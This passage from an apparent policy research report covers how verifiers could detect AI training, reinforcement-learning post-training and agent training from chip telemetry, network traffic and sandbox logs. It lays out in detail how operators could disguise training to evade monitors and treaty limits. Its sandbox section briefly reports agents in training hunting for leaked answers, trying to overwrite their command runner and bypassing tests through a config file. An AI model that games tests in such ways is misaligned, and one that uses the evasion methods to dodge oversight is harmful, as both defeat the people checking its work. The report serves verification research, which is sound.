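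Asynchronous systems remove many of the gaps. The generating chips put finished rollouts in a buffer, and the training chips take them from it while generation continues. Some rollouts will come from slightly outdated weights, but training tolerates this up to a point. Hugging Face found that 16 open-source libraries had adopted this design. Sensor readings from a generating chip in a well-run asynchronous system probably look very much like those from a chip running a busy chatbot service.

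The training chips are more distinctive, although they may not look like chips in a pretraining run. In four asynchronous setups that Chen and colleagues describe, the training pool spent between 30% and 74% of its time waiting for rollouts. In one setup, it reached only 10.5% of its peak arithmetic speed. Because the training pool is often idle, an operator can slow it down with little effect on the job's throughput. In all four of Sharma and colleagues' asynchronous tests, their controller slowed only the training chips, to between about half and three-quarters of their normal peak clock speed, and the whole job lost less than 2% of its throughput. Slower chips would draw less power and have shorter idle gaps.

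An asynchronous system may still leave a trace on its generating chips just after the weights change. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a cluster of H200s where the generating chips recompute their caches after every weight transfer, so that the caches match the new weights. This should produce a burst of what looks like prompt reading on all those chips at once, a pattern that unrelated user requests would rarely produce. Other systems let unfinished answers continue with the old cache, so they don't show this burst.

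### Weight transfer as a marker

Repeated weight transfer is the most promising sign of RL that uses separate pools of chips for generation and training. A chatbot service can run the same weights for weeks, but the generating chips in RL need new ones after every update or every few updates. A full copy of the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example is 140 gigabytes. If training produced new weights every ten minutes, a tap between the pools would record a one-way burst of that size six times an hour for each copy of the model. In gradient exchange, by contrast, each training chip both sends and receives.

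Chip counters are less likely to show the weight transfer, which typically takes 20 to 500 milliseconds according to Hugging Face. The least disruptive systems interrupt generation for 1 to 10 milliseconds, between one token and the next. A program that reads NVML once a second would usually miss such an interruption. If the phases take turns on the same chips, the weights may not cross the network.

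Detecting RL from network traffic also depends on where the tap is. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes RL for a model that operates a computer, in which the practice tasks run on rented machines outside the GPU cluster. Weight transfers and gradient exchanges stay inside the cluster, while the outside connection carries control messages, prompts, screenshots, generated tokens and compressed records of finished attempts. A tap on that connection would record traffic much like that of an ordinary computer-use agent serving customers, so the verifier would need taps between the cluster's servers.

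Even there, frequent weight loading can have innocent causes. Companies load weights when they release a new version, replace a broken server or add capacity to meet demand. Services that host many models may do it constantly. One task in *Singularity-Bench* was to run 28 models on 16 GPUs. One submitted system made four of the largest models share a slot, which then spent most of the test loading weights. That slot could look more suspicious than RL if judged only by its volume of traffic.

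However, a hosting service loads the same files repeatedly, whereas RL sends new weights each time. A verifier could tell them apart by comparing hashes of the transferred data, if it had hashes it could trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes hashing traffic on the wires that leave a cluster, but this check would need hashes from the wires inside the cluster.

Small updates are harder to detect. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports an RL run in which 14 Apple computers in four countries generated the rollouts and a single NVIDIA B200 did the training. The model had 8.3 billion weights, and the copy on each Mac took up 9 gigabytes. The B200 produced a new version about every ten minutes, but each update was only about 1/110 the size of a full copy.

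The method works because the Macs store weights less precisely than the trainer does. Suppose a weight on the Mac can only take values 0.001 apart, and each update moves the trainer's more precise value by 0.000001. The Mac's value may then stay the same for hundreds of updates. About 99% of the rounded weights don't change from one update to the next, so the trainer sends only those that do, and the Mac reconstructs exactly the copy a full download would have given it.

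Dividing a 9-gigabyte update by 110 gives about 80 megabytes, or roughly 140 kilobytes a second when spread over ten minutes. That is close to the 100 kilobytes of text a second that the busy inference server in the earlier example exchanged with its users. The rollout traffic is also hard to recognize as training, because each Mac uploads groups of answers as they finish, which produces a steady stream. The trainer publishes a full copy every twentieth version, but only machines that join late or fall behind need to download it.

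LoRA also makes weight transfers smaller. Hugging Face estimates that sending only the small added matrices takes about 50 megabytes, compared with many gigabytes for the whole model, and eight of the libraries it surveyed can do this. So although large, frequent transfers of new weights would be good evidence of RL, their absence would be only weak evidence against it, especially if the operator already compresses transfers to save bandwidth.

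### Idle tails and repeated prompts

Idle tails appear when most of a batch is finished and a few long answers are still running. Chips fall idle one after another, and the pattern repeats with every batch. *LLM-PowerTrace* found that GPUs serving a continuous flow of requests alternate between reading prompts and decoding without dropping to idle power, so repeated drops would look unusual in a busy service. A large offline job, such as sorting a company's documents, can also end with a few chips still working, but this normally happens only once.

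Idle chips are expensive, so developers are working hard to eliminate idle tails. He et al. used the lengths of earlier answers to predict which prompts would take longest, then balanced long and short answers across successive batches. Together with faster text generation, this made their system up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones. In one of Chen et al.'s runs, the generating chips started more rollouts than the trainer needed and discarded about 60% of them, many unfinished. Asynchronous systems don't have to wait for the whole batch to finish. Idle tails are therefore most useful for recognizing simple or poorly optimized RL systems, since a serious developer is unlikely to keep them.

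Prompts repeat in two ways during RL. He et al. usually generated 16 answers to each prompt, and they report that a full run typically goes through the same set of prompts 50 to 100 times. Physical readings show this repetition only indirectly. The inference software can read a shared prompt once and reuse the cache for the whole group of answers, which reduces prompt reading relative to decode. However, power readings can't be used to distinguish this from a service with short prompts and long answers.

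A verifier that can read the requests can find the repetition, but ordinary services repeat text too. Coding agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. In the real traffic that *Singularity-Bench* replayed, the median request had 89,000 prompt tokens, most of them shared with the previous turn. Developers also run the same test questions many times when they evaluate a model.

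The answers would be more revealing than the prompts. He and colleagues found that 75 to 95% of the tokens in an answer could be reused from answers to the same prompt in the previous pass through the data. A steady drift in one direction over many passes, such as answers getting longer and more often correct, would suggest that the model's weights were changing. Answers from a fixed model being evaluated should vary randomly without this drift. But a verifier would need access to the model's inputs and outputs to make this check, which telemetry is supposed to make unnecessary.

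### Could a small training pool go unseen?

Because most of the computing in RL post-training is inference, a small separate training pool might go unseen.

The minimum size of the training pool depends on the model. Chen and colleagues used 64 chips for training and 192 for generation in one run, and 128 for each in another. The training chips waited 30% of the time in the first run and 74% in the second, so about 45 and 33 chips working continuously could have done the same training. With the generation chips unchanged, these smaller training pools would be about a fifth of each run's total. Sharma and colleagues often used more chips for training than for generation, in one case 32 for training and 8 for generation.

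Memory also sets a minimum size for the training pool. The model in Chen and colleagues' first run has 235 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, full training needs about 3.8 terabytes, enough to fill 27 H200s before storing any intermediate results. An operator can move some of that data to the servers' main memory, as Chen and colleagues did, but the training pool for a model of this size would probably still exceed 16 H100s, the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring. Small models and LoRA need less memory, so their training pools may stay under the limit, as Miahi's single-chip pool did.

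Within a monitored data center, the size of the training pool mainly affects how likely a verifier is to sample it. If a verifier puts probes on 30 randomly chosen servers and 20% of all servers are training, the chance that every probe misses the pool is about 0.1%. If only 1% are training, the chance is 74%. Monitoring every server would remove this problem, and the pool's readings might then be fairly easy to classify. Miahi's training chip waited only about two seconds between steps, so its readings should look much like those of a chip doing ordinary fine-tuning.

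A verifier could also find the run through the chips that generate rollouts. If rollouts use most of the computing, they are also most of what the operator has to explain. Under the accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose, an operator has to attribute chip-hours to permitted jobs, and a large amount of text generated for no users would stand out. The operator might say it was testing a model or generating research data. The verifier could then rerun a sample of the declared work. If the model's weights were changing every few minutes, its outputs should stop matching those of the declared model, although small updates may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the calculations.

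This reply seems stronger than the one about pool size because it doesn't depend on finding the training chips. But it requires declarations and access to some of the work, so it goes beyond classifying workloads from telemetry.

### No classifier tested on RL

No published study appears to have tested a workload classifier on RL post-training. Neither Rahman and Tajdari's recordings nor Gargiulo and Kulp's include it, and *LLM-PowerTrace* uses fine-tuning to represent training.

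The closest test to RL used one of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises, which mixed each portion of training with 2, 5, 10 or 20 portions of inference. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise detected it 87.3% of the time on average. The proportions are similar to those in RL, but the timing is different. An RL system can generate text for an hour before it updates the weights, so many windows would contain no training. The classifier might detect the update easily and still label nearly the whole run "inference".

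Detectors that search for a rhythm in a building's power may miss RL training for a similar reason. Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for patterns that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second, but a ten-minute RL cycle repeats only about 0.0017 times a second. Faster steps may occur during weight updates, but only in that phase or in the training pool, where they would be a smaller part of the building's total power.

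The problem is likely to grow as developers do more RL, because more of what they call training then consists of inference on the chips. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training the open model Olmo 3 32B for reasoning used 17 times as much data-center energy as post-training its instruction-following version, mainly because of rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts use the same inference software as deployed models. According to Hugging Face, on-policy distillation follows the same pattern as RL, except that a second model evaluates the text instead of a scoring program.

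The readings can also change as a model learns. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the model's tool calls per task rose from 20 to 51. Because the model read more text from its tools, the work shifted toward prompt reading, whose chip use is closer to that of training. In a math run, longer answers would instead shift the work toward decode.

A useful test would therefore need separate labels for each chip and for the group it belongs to. A generating chip is performing inference while its group is training a model, and a classifier that sees only the chip can't reasonably be expected to detect the training. Researchers would have to record both pools in all three layouts, along with the traffic between them, and then test the classifier on a layout that they had not used to fit it. The permitted workloads would need to include large offline jobs, repeated evaluations and services that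 often load new models, since these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

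## Sandboxed programs as a sign of agent training

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or clicking on a screen. The model only writes text, so training it by reinforcement learning requires a computer to carry out each action and return the result. A coding agent needs a copy of the software it is changing. A computer-use agent needs websites or a desktop to practice on, as in *CUA-Sandbox* (2026).

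These computers have to be isolated because agents in training do a lot of damage. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes agents at the Chinese company DeepSeek that searched log files for leaked answers and tried to overwrite the program that runs their commands. One agent crashed a machine's operating system just by searching every file on it. Developers run each attempt at a task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can delete afterward. Many sandboxes are containers, which have their own files and programs but share an operating-system kernel with other containers on the same machine. Developers run riskier tasks in virtual machines, which each have their own kernel.

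Sandboxes mostly run on ordinary processors (CPUs), so they leave evidence that a chip's counters or a current probe can't record.

### One coding task from start to teardown

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in how a Python library reads dates. The bug is invented, but the steps are the ones *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes for a system at Amazon.

1. **Start.** The training program requests a sandbox, usually with two virtual CPU cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A server loads the task's image, a package that contains the library's code before the fix and all the software it needs. In one set of measurements, this took a median of 4.1 seconds if the server already had the image and 17.4 seconds if it had to download it.
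2. **Work.** The model, running on accelerators elsewhere, reads the bug report and writes a command. A small program in the sandbox runs the command and sends back the output, which the model reads before writing the next one. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, give 30 to 50 such turns as the usual range for this kind of task.
3. **Extraction.** When the agent stops, the training program collects its changes to the code. It leaves out test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.
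4. **Scoring.** The training program starts another sandbox from the same image, applies the changes and runs the official tests. The results determine the score.
5. **Teardown.** The training program deletes both sandboxes and sends the score to the chips that update the weights.

Yan and colleagues made eight attempts per task so that they could compare the scores. They usually used four tasks per update, which required at least 64 sandboxes, half of them for scoring.

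### What this leaves outside the accelerators

The most visible sign of agent training is a burst of container starts. In two weeks of October 2026, Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. In one group of runs, requests averaged 1.8 a second but reached 132 a second when two runs started together.

DeepSeek works on a larger scale. According to Huang and colleagues, one installation of about 160 servers handles 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to 380,000 open at once. It starts an average of 35 sandboxes a second and more than 5,000 a second at peak, and a single job can request 32,000. Cursor trained its commercial coding agent, Composer, with hundreds of thousands of sandboxes running at once. But agent training can also be small. One task in *Singularity-Bench* trains a coding agent on four GPUs with 655 practice tasks.

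The CPU load comes in short bursts. Amazon's sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next command, and about 90% of DeepSeek's used no more than 5% of their requested CPU capacity. *AgentLens* (2026) found that commands use the CPU heavily while they run, often occupying more than one full core. DeepSeek has put as many as 3,200 containers on one server, where the bursts from unrelated attempts would largely blend together. A verifier would therefore need records for each sandbox, not just a meter on the server. A meter on the building would be even less useful, since Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs they serve.

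Storage systems may record many reads of the same image. In one of Amazon's runs, about 80% of requests for an image came less than ten seconds after the previous request for it. But operators have good reasons to reduce these reads. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a system that keeps copies of images on each server. DeepSeek's servers fetch only the files that a sandbox opens, which made up 4 to 13% of the image in its samples.

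Traffic between the sandboxes and the model servers is light. Gao and colleagues report at most 2.7 megabytes per exchange, compared with tens of gigabytes for a transfer of the weights. The traffic's stop-and-go pattern could help identify an agent, but it wouldn't show whether the agent is being trained, because deployed agents produce the same pattern.

Accelerators sometimes wait for tools, and their own readings can show this. In a test on 32 GPUs, Gao and colleagues found that an average training step took 366 seconds, with 54% spent generating text, 23% training and 15% starting sandboxes. When some sandboxes failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the rollout phase. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder effect. Each chip could handle 64 attempts at once, but on average only 76.5% of these slots were active because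 the other attempts were waiting for tools.

A verifier can't rely on these waits, because better scheduling removes many of them. *Part II* (2025) describes ROLL Flash, a training system that cut a coding-agent run from 10.22 to 8.32 hours by letting the chips work on other attempts while a tool ran. Chips can also wait for reasons other than sandboxes. In three groups of Amazon's runs, the training chips spent 65 to 78% of each step waiting for data. Yan and colleagues traced the causes in a sample of steps and found that starting the agents' sandboxes accounted for at most 0.9% of step time.

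### Four other users of sandboxes

This sandbox activity shows that an agent is probably running, but not that its weights are being updated. The table compares agent training with four other kinds of workload on three further signs. The entries describe typical practice, and nobody appears to have measured how often a verifier using these signs would be wrong.

| Work | Many parallel attempts at one task | Automatic scoring | Timing tied to weight changes |
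|---|---|---|---|
| RL training of an agent | Yes, often 8 or 16 | Yes | Yes, but sometimes hard to detect |
| Commercial coding agent | Uncommon | Uncommon | Only when a new version comes out |
| Capability evaluation | Common | Yes | Only if it tests a model still in training |
| Synthetic data generation | Common | Common | No |
| Software testing without AI | Many tests from one image | Yes | No |

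A commercial coding agent uses a sandbox much as an agent in training does. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code on 144 programming tasks, each in its own container. Tasks took about 5 to 11 minutes on average, depending on the model, and 55 to 60% of that time went to starting up and running tools. CPU use averaged 8 to 13% of one core, with sudden peaks. In at least 85% of tasks, the agent tested its own work by running the same test command three or more times in a row, so tests running inside a sandbox don't prove that a training program is scoring the result.

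The pattern across sandboxes is more helpful, because training starts a group of identical copies together, while customers bring different projects at different times. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that deployed coding agents also commonly use a separate container for each request. Gao and colleagues' system can also start more attempts than it needs and stop the slow ones once enough have finished. A commercial service would have little reason to abandon one customer's job because another customer's had finished. Internet access is another clue, since Amazon blocks outgoing connections from its coding sandboxes by default, while a customer's agent often needs to download something.

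Some companies train agents and serve users on the same system. Cursor adapted the infrastructure of its commercial Background Agents for training, and *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating rollouts on GPUs that are also serving users. A verifier would have to classify each job on such a system separately, because a single label for the system would not show that it does both.

A capability evaluation is harder to distinguish from agent training. Huang and colleagues say that it follows a similar path to RL, except that the results are used to measure the model instead of updating it. Repeated attempts at the same task don't prove that a workload is training. Yan and colleagues made eight attempts at each of 112 tasks when they evaluated their trained models, the same number per task as in training.

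The total number of attempts at each task may be a better guide. One group of 32 Amazon runs created 79,861 sandboxes for attempts at 24 tasks, or about 100 per task in each run, far more than the eight in the evaluation. But this works only when the developer has few tasks, because a developer with a very large number of them has little need to repeat one a hundred times. At DeepSeek, the median container image was used for three sandboxes within a job, though that figure includes evaluation and data construction, so it doesn't measure training alone. Hugging Face reports that the Chinese company MiniMax used over a hundred thousand different agent programs and environments.

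Evaluations can be evidence of training. Developers test a model periodically during training, so if the same evaluation recurs every few hours on slightly different weights, someone is probably training the model elsewhere.

**Synthetic data generation** can show both of the most easily observed signs. A developer has a fixed model attempt each task many times, scores the attempts automatically, and keeps the successful ones as examples for later training. The sandbox activity could be the same as in RL. To distinguish it from RL, the verifier would need to establish that the weights stayed the same, and even then the developer might train on the data the following week.

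**Software testing without AI** should be the easiest workload to distinguish from agent training. Software companies often check each code change by starting containers from one image, running tests and deleting the containers. Like agent training, this produces bursts of activity, repeated image reads and automatic scores. But the tests don't pause every few seconds to wait for a model, and they exchange no traffic with model servers. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of cloud workloads, CPU use was 80 to 100% for conventional batch jobs, several times the average for a coding agent.

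Only the timing of weight changes separates training from both evaluation and data generation. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the software interrupted unfinished attempts at every weight update and kept their sandboxes for later. The backlog of interrupted attempts grew after steps 5, 10 and 15, which matched the timing of the updates. A sandbox log from such a run should show many sessions going idle at the same time, at regular intervals.

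Asynchronous systems such as Amazon's leave other attempts running while the weights change, so their logs may show no pause. The verifier would then have to match the sandbox log against weight transfers inside the GPU cluster. Pauses can also occur without a weight update. DeepSeek pauses all of a job's sandboxes when another job takes over its GPUs, which would look much the same in a log as a pause for an update.

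### Agent training that needs few sandboxes

A developer can train an agent without running sandboxes during training. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on recordings of successful attempts, which may come from sandboxes run months earlier or at another company. This training should be easier to detect from accelerator telemetry because it is ordinary fine-tuning.

RL training can also use simulated tools instead of real ones. In *SWE-World* (2026), one model predicts what the agent's commands would return and another predicts the final score, so the system needs no task containers. It still uses a simple sandbox for part of the feedback, but much of the work moves from CPUs to model servers, and a verifier that counts container starts would miss the run.

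Other methods keep the real tools but remove the burst of container starts. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives each attempt an isolated workspace without a container. It still has to copy files and start programs, so records of disk and CPU activity might reveal it. DeepSeek runs short, self-contained programs in containers that it prepares in advance and reuses. Amazon tried reusing its scoring sandboxes after checking that they were clean, and created 29% fewer as a result.

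Training can also use customers' sessions with a product. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of a post by Cursor, the company turns billions of tokens from user sessions into reward signals and releases a new checkpoint every five hours. These sessions are commercial work, and customers don't run eight copies of the same task to help Cursor train. The remaining clue is the release of about 34 new sets of weights a week, which would be very unusual for a service that wasn't training on its traffic.

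The absence of sandboxes is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training an agent. It is even weaker evidence that nobody is doing RL of any kind, because many math problems need no tools.

### Who holds the evidence

Accelerator telemetry misses most of this activity because the sandboxes run on other machines. Gao and colleagues put them on separate CPU clusters, and *InfiX-V1* keeps them in a different part of the network from the GPUs. The accelerator receives a command's output as more input text, so its power draw would be much the same whether that text came from a training task or a customer's computer.

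Sometimes the sandboxes belong to another company, as when Chen and colleagues rented theirs from Modal and Prime Intellect. Only the developer would then have all the data. The sandbox company would have the start times, the lifetimes and probably the images, while the owner of the GPUs would have the chip readings and perhaps a record of weight transfers.

The evidence can be even more scattered. Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive* describes training that used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, and sent updated weights through ordinary cloud storage to Fireworks, a separate inference company. DeepSeek runs its own sandboxes but sends some to rented cloud machines when its servers are more than 80% full, so the cloud company's records would cover only part of a run.

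Renting does help a verifier in one way, because a developer can't easily forge records that another company keeps. Sandbox companies may already know who their largest customers are. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 attempts at once, they exceeded their account's limits and some sandboxes took an hour to start. Modal, their provider, later raised the limits. A provider could ask what the sandboxes are for before raising a customer's limits. But a developer could split its sandboxes among several providers, and reporting rules based on accelerators or arithmetic would probably not cover a company that rents out only CPUs.

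If the sandboxes are outside the GPU cluster, a verifier could also record the traffic between the two. The taps proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* would capture calls to rented sandboxes but miss calls to sandboxes inside the cluster. DeepSeek's system already sends every request between its GPU servers and its sandboxes through one gateway. That gateway would be a convenient place to keep a log, but DeepSeek controls it.

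## What it costs to disguise training

An operator can hide many of the signs described so far, but usually has to train more slowly to do it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that "defenders are structurally favored". Their argument has four steps:

1. Training needs a backward pass and weight updates, and inference needs neither.
2. Those operations leave physical traces.
3. Hiding the traces slows the training.
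4. At frontier scale, the slowdown costs too much.

If this is right, a verifier can rely on an imperfect classifier, as long as disguising the training well enough to evade it costs more than the prohibited model is worth.

The claims about what training needs and what traces it leaves are fairly secure for a run as a whole, although an operator can confine an RL run's backward passes to a small pool of chips. The claims about the overhead of hiding training are weaker, because it depends on which trace the operator hides, what else its chips are doing and how much overhead it can accept. Some traces can be hidden with very little overhead. Meta's power-smoothing program, for example, slowed training by less than 3%.

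### The price in chip-hours

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much their four disguises slowed training on four models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They counted only the tokens the model really trained on, and compared the rate with full fine-tuning of the same model. If a disguise loses a fraction *p* of the throughput, the same training takes

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

times as many chip-hours. The smallest loss was 28.1%, which works out at 1 ÷ 0.719, or about 1.4 times the chip-hours. The largest was 69.3%, or about 3.3 times.

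The most effective disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of a data center's power was making training steps very uneven. This didn't reduce throughput, but the model learned less from each operation. In small-scale training, reaching the same error took 93 to 267% more computation.

| Disguise | Measured cost | Multiple of an undisguised run |
|---|---|---|
| Update in pieces | 28–56% of throughput | 1.4–2.3 |
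| Throttling | 39–42% of throughput | 1.6–1.7 |
| Dilution with inference | 48–56% of throughput | 1.9–2.3 |
| Diluted LoRA | 34–69% of throughput | 1.5–3.3 |
| Very uneven steps | 93–267% more computing | 1.9–3.7 |

Disguises that use more chip-hours tend to be harder to detect. Splitting the update into pieces used the fewest chip-hours of any disguise for the two largest models, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected it every time. Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect and, for three of the four models, used the most chip-hours. But for the largest model it used only 1.5 times the chip-hours of undisguised training, so a verifier can't count on good disguises requiring a lot of extra compute.

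A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at the speed the draft treaty assumes would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days. Disguising the run would extend that to between 161 and 378 days, based on Gargiulo and Kulp's range of penalties. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from $56 million to between $77 million and $181 million. These estimates are rough at best because the penalties come from a single GPU.

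Rahman and Tajdari call the economics of disguise "unviable at frontier scale", but they did not measure how much their disguises slow training. One family of disguises left the chip idle for up to 95% of the time, which would multiply the chip-hours needed by up to 20. But an operator would choose the mildest disguise that works, which would probably add far fewer chip-hours.

### Smaller updates and spare energy

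LoRA restricts which weights can change, which limits what the model can learn. The throughput figures don't measure this limit. LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning, and the throughput loss in the table comes from the inference mixed in with it. The limit on learning nearly rules out LoRA for an operator who wants to pretrain a new model, but it may hardly matter to one who wants to add a skill to an existing model. LoRA therefore weakens the cost argument mainly where a rule caps further training of existing models. Gargiulo and Kulp think the important next step is to look for disguises that keep the flexibility of full fine-tuning, whose overhead nobody has yet estimated.

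Rahman and Tajdari consider energy the hardest trace to hide, but it constrains an operator only as far as the verifier can account for it. In Kimpson and colleagues' worst case for an A100, a power meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

The verifier's worst case is when declared work fills 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. A 16-bit operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so if the declared work actually uses the lower one, the difference is enough energy for hidden 8-bit work equal to 90% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power could hide the energy for another 26%. The total of 116% just fits in the remaining 58% of the time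 because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast.

That is an upper bound, and an operator may not be able to reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. Their tightest bound is 5.9%. At peak speed, even that share of the capacity of 10,000 A100s is about 6 × 10^24 operations a year, or six times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

### Inference the operator needed anyway

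Gargiulo and Kulp's penalty for dilution treats the added inference as waste. For a company with customers, it may be revenue.

Suppose a company needs 7,000 chips to serve its users and wants to use another 3,000 for forbidden training. It could give the two jobs separate chips, or spread both over all 10,000, so that each chip trains 30% of the time. The total number of chip-hours is about the same either way. The company would still lose something by spreading the jobs, since switching between them takes time, training needs more memory, and users may notice slower answers. But the loss could be far below the 48 to 56% that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

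The size of a company's inference business limits how much training it can hide this way. If a disguise needs ten hours of inference for every hour of training, then hiding 1,000 chips' worth of training takes 10,000 chips' worth of real inference demand. The companies with the most users can therefore hide the most training, and they tend to be the ones that a limit on frontier training is meant to restrain. I think this is the most serious objection to the cost argument.

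A verifier's best response is to check the inference itself. Kimpson's declared-work check flagged every window of training hidden beside declared inference, but the lowest-scoring window only narrowly passed the alarm threshold, at 0.658 against 0.629. Resampling the calibration recordings moved the threshold as high as 0.641. None of the disguises had been adjusted to beat that detector, and a determined operator would presumably try.

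A verifier could use the traffic records proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to rerun a sample of the real inference and estimate how much chip time the inference needed. The verifier could then ask what the chips did with the rest of their time.

### Operators who can pay or wait

A government may be willing to disguise training even at a cost that would ruin a business. A reply to Rahman and Tajdari, posted online in July 2026, makes this point about anyone preparing for catastrophic misuse, because they can both pay and wait. It suggests that only measures such as location checks, chip registries and remote shutdown would work against them.

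How long it makes sense to wait depends on what everyone else is doing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest sensible training run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending),

where each term is a continuous yearly growth rate. Anyone who trains for longer than this will lose to someone who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. At recent growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, Rahman assumes that hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which raises the limit to 740 days.

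The 10^26 run from the earlier example took 116 days undisguised and 161 to 378 days disguised. Every disguise would push it past the sensible limit at recent growth rates, but none would under the treaty. Strict rules therefore make the slowdown from disguise easier to tolerate. A company that trains at a third of its normal speed falls behind in an open race, but it pulls ahead if nobody else is training.

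An operator can also limit the penalty by disguising only part of its work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes violators who do their research in small secret data centers and use large monitored clusters only for the final training. Only that stage would need a disguise. Better algorithms found in secret would also reduce the computing it requires. Rahman cites an estimate that algorithms have recently cut the computing needed for pretraining threefold each year. At that rate, a year's progress would nearly offset the largest penalty Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

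A slower run gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to discover it. If each day brought an independent 1% chance of discovery, a 100-day run would have a 63% chance of being caught, and a run 3.3 times as long would have a 96% chance. This calculation is more convincing for whistleblowers than for classifiers, because a classifier's results from one day to the next are not independent.

### Training that rarely synchronizes

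Training methods that let groups of chips work independently for many steps weaken the traffic pattern that helps reveal training on many GPUs. They also let an operator move training out of the monitored data center entirely.

Rahman simulated an operator who spreads a run over many small sites, none more powerful than 16 H100s, and connects them by ordinary internet lines. No site is large enough to need registration under the draft treaty, so no classifier would receive its telemetry. The table gives the cheapest hardware that could pass each threshold within two years.

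| Threshold in operations | Rule that uses it | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | California's law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

At 10^25 operations, spreading the run across many sites costs about three times as much as training in one place, which is in the same range as the disguises above. The cost rises steeply for larger runs. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 operations multiplies the computing by 100 and the hardware bill by about 2,400. The resulting model is also worse, because its separate copies drift apart during training and small sites can't hold a large model. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model no better than a well-planned central run of about a fifth the size.

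These results support the claim that hiding training is unaffordable at the frontier, at least for private companies, but they badly undermine it for lower limits, since almost any AI startup could find $1.6 million. The estimates for the largest runs are also the least certain, because the largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and the experiments behind the efficiency formulas used at most 16 copies of a model.

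Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help much. Rahman calculates that each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, below the average upload speed of a US household, and that the operator could make the traffic irregular without slowing the chips. Rahman recommends chip registries with location checks, surprise inspections, whistleblower programs, and a registration limit that counts memory as well as speed. Counting memory would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by roughly half. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not against states.

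Rare synchronization is much less of a threat to detection inside a monitored data center. Each group of chips still runs forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates, so its readings should still look like training. But the verifier loses the evidence that several groups belong to one run.

### When the operator has seen the classifier

Most of these costs apply to an operator who has to guess how the classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari call the case where the operator knows a "disaster scenario", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The July 2026 reply argues that nobody would have to steal the classifier, because an agreement between rival states would have to let both of them inspect it.

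The reply seems right for a treaty. A cloud company that monitors its customers, or a regulator that monitors domestic companies, is more likely to keep its classifier secret, so Rahman and Tajdari's description is more reasonable in those cases.

The dispute affects whether the more relevant test result is the best attack's 94% success against the known classifier or the 43 to 87% detection rate after refitting. The detection rate assumes that the operator keeps using attacks designed for the old version. If the treaty lets the operator inspect every new version, it can adapt its attacks each time, and the 94% is more relevant. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether an informed operator can always evade detection and how much doing so would slow its training. Without an estimate of that slowdown, we can't tell whether the cost argument holds against an informed operator.

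The reply proposes publishing the methods and keeping only the measurement schedule secret, with new random draws for each audit. This should work well against an operator that drops its disguise whenever nobody is measuring. If the operator trains undisguised 10% of the time and the verifier takes 24 readings a day at random moments, the chance that every reading misses the undisguised training is 0.9^24, or about 8%, after one day and 0.6% after two. To avoid detection, the operator would have to keep up its disguise all the time and accept the full overhead.

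Measuring at secret times doesn't help if the operator has tuned its training to fool the public classifier in every measurement window, because a surprise reading will be as misleading as a scheduled one. The times also can't stay secret if the operator can tell when a measurement starts, as it probably could with a profiler. Where measurement has low enough overhead to run continuously, as with NVML counters, there are no measurement times to keep secret.

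It would be more useful to keep secret which servers get probes and which declared jobs the verifier reruns. A rerun compares the job's actual results with the declared ones, so knowing the classifier's blind spots wouldn't help the operator pass it. Both sides would need to trust the selection, but the verifier could publish a hash of the schedule beforehand and reveal the schedule afterward.

### Splitting a run among providers

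Cloud customers can hide a run's size while barely slowing it by training at one provider until the run nears the reporting limit, then continuing from the saved weights at another. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) call this the most straightforward and economical option, because the training stays almost the same. They also consider runs split across several providers in parallel and jobs disguised as something else.

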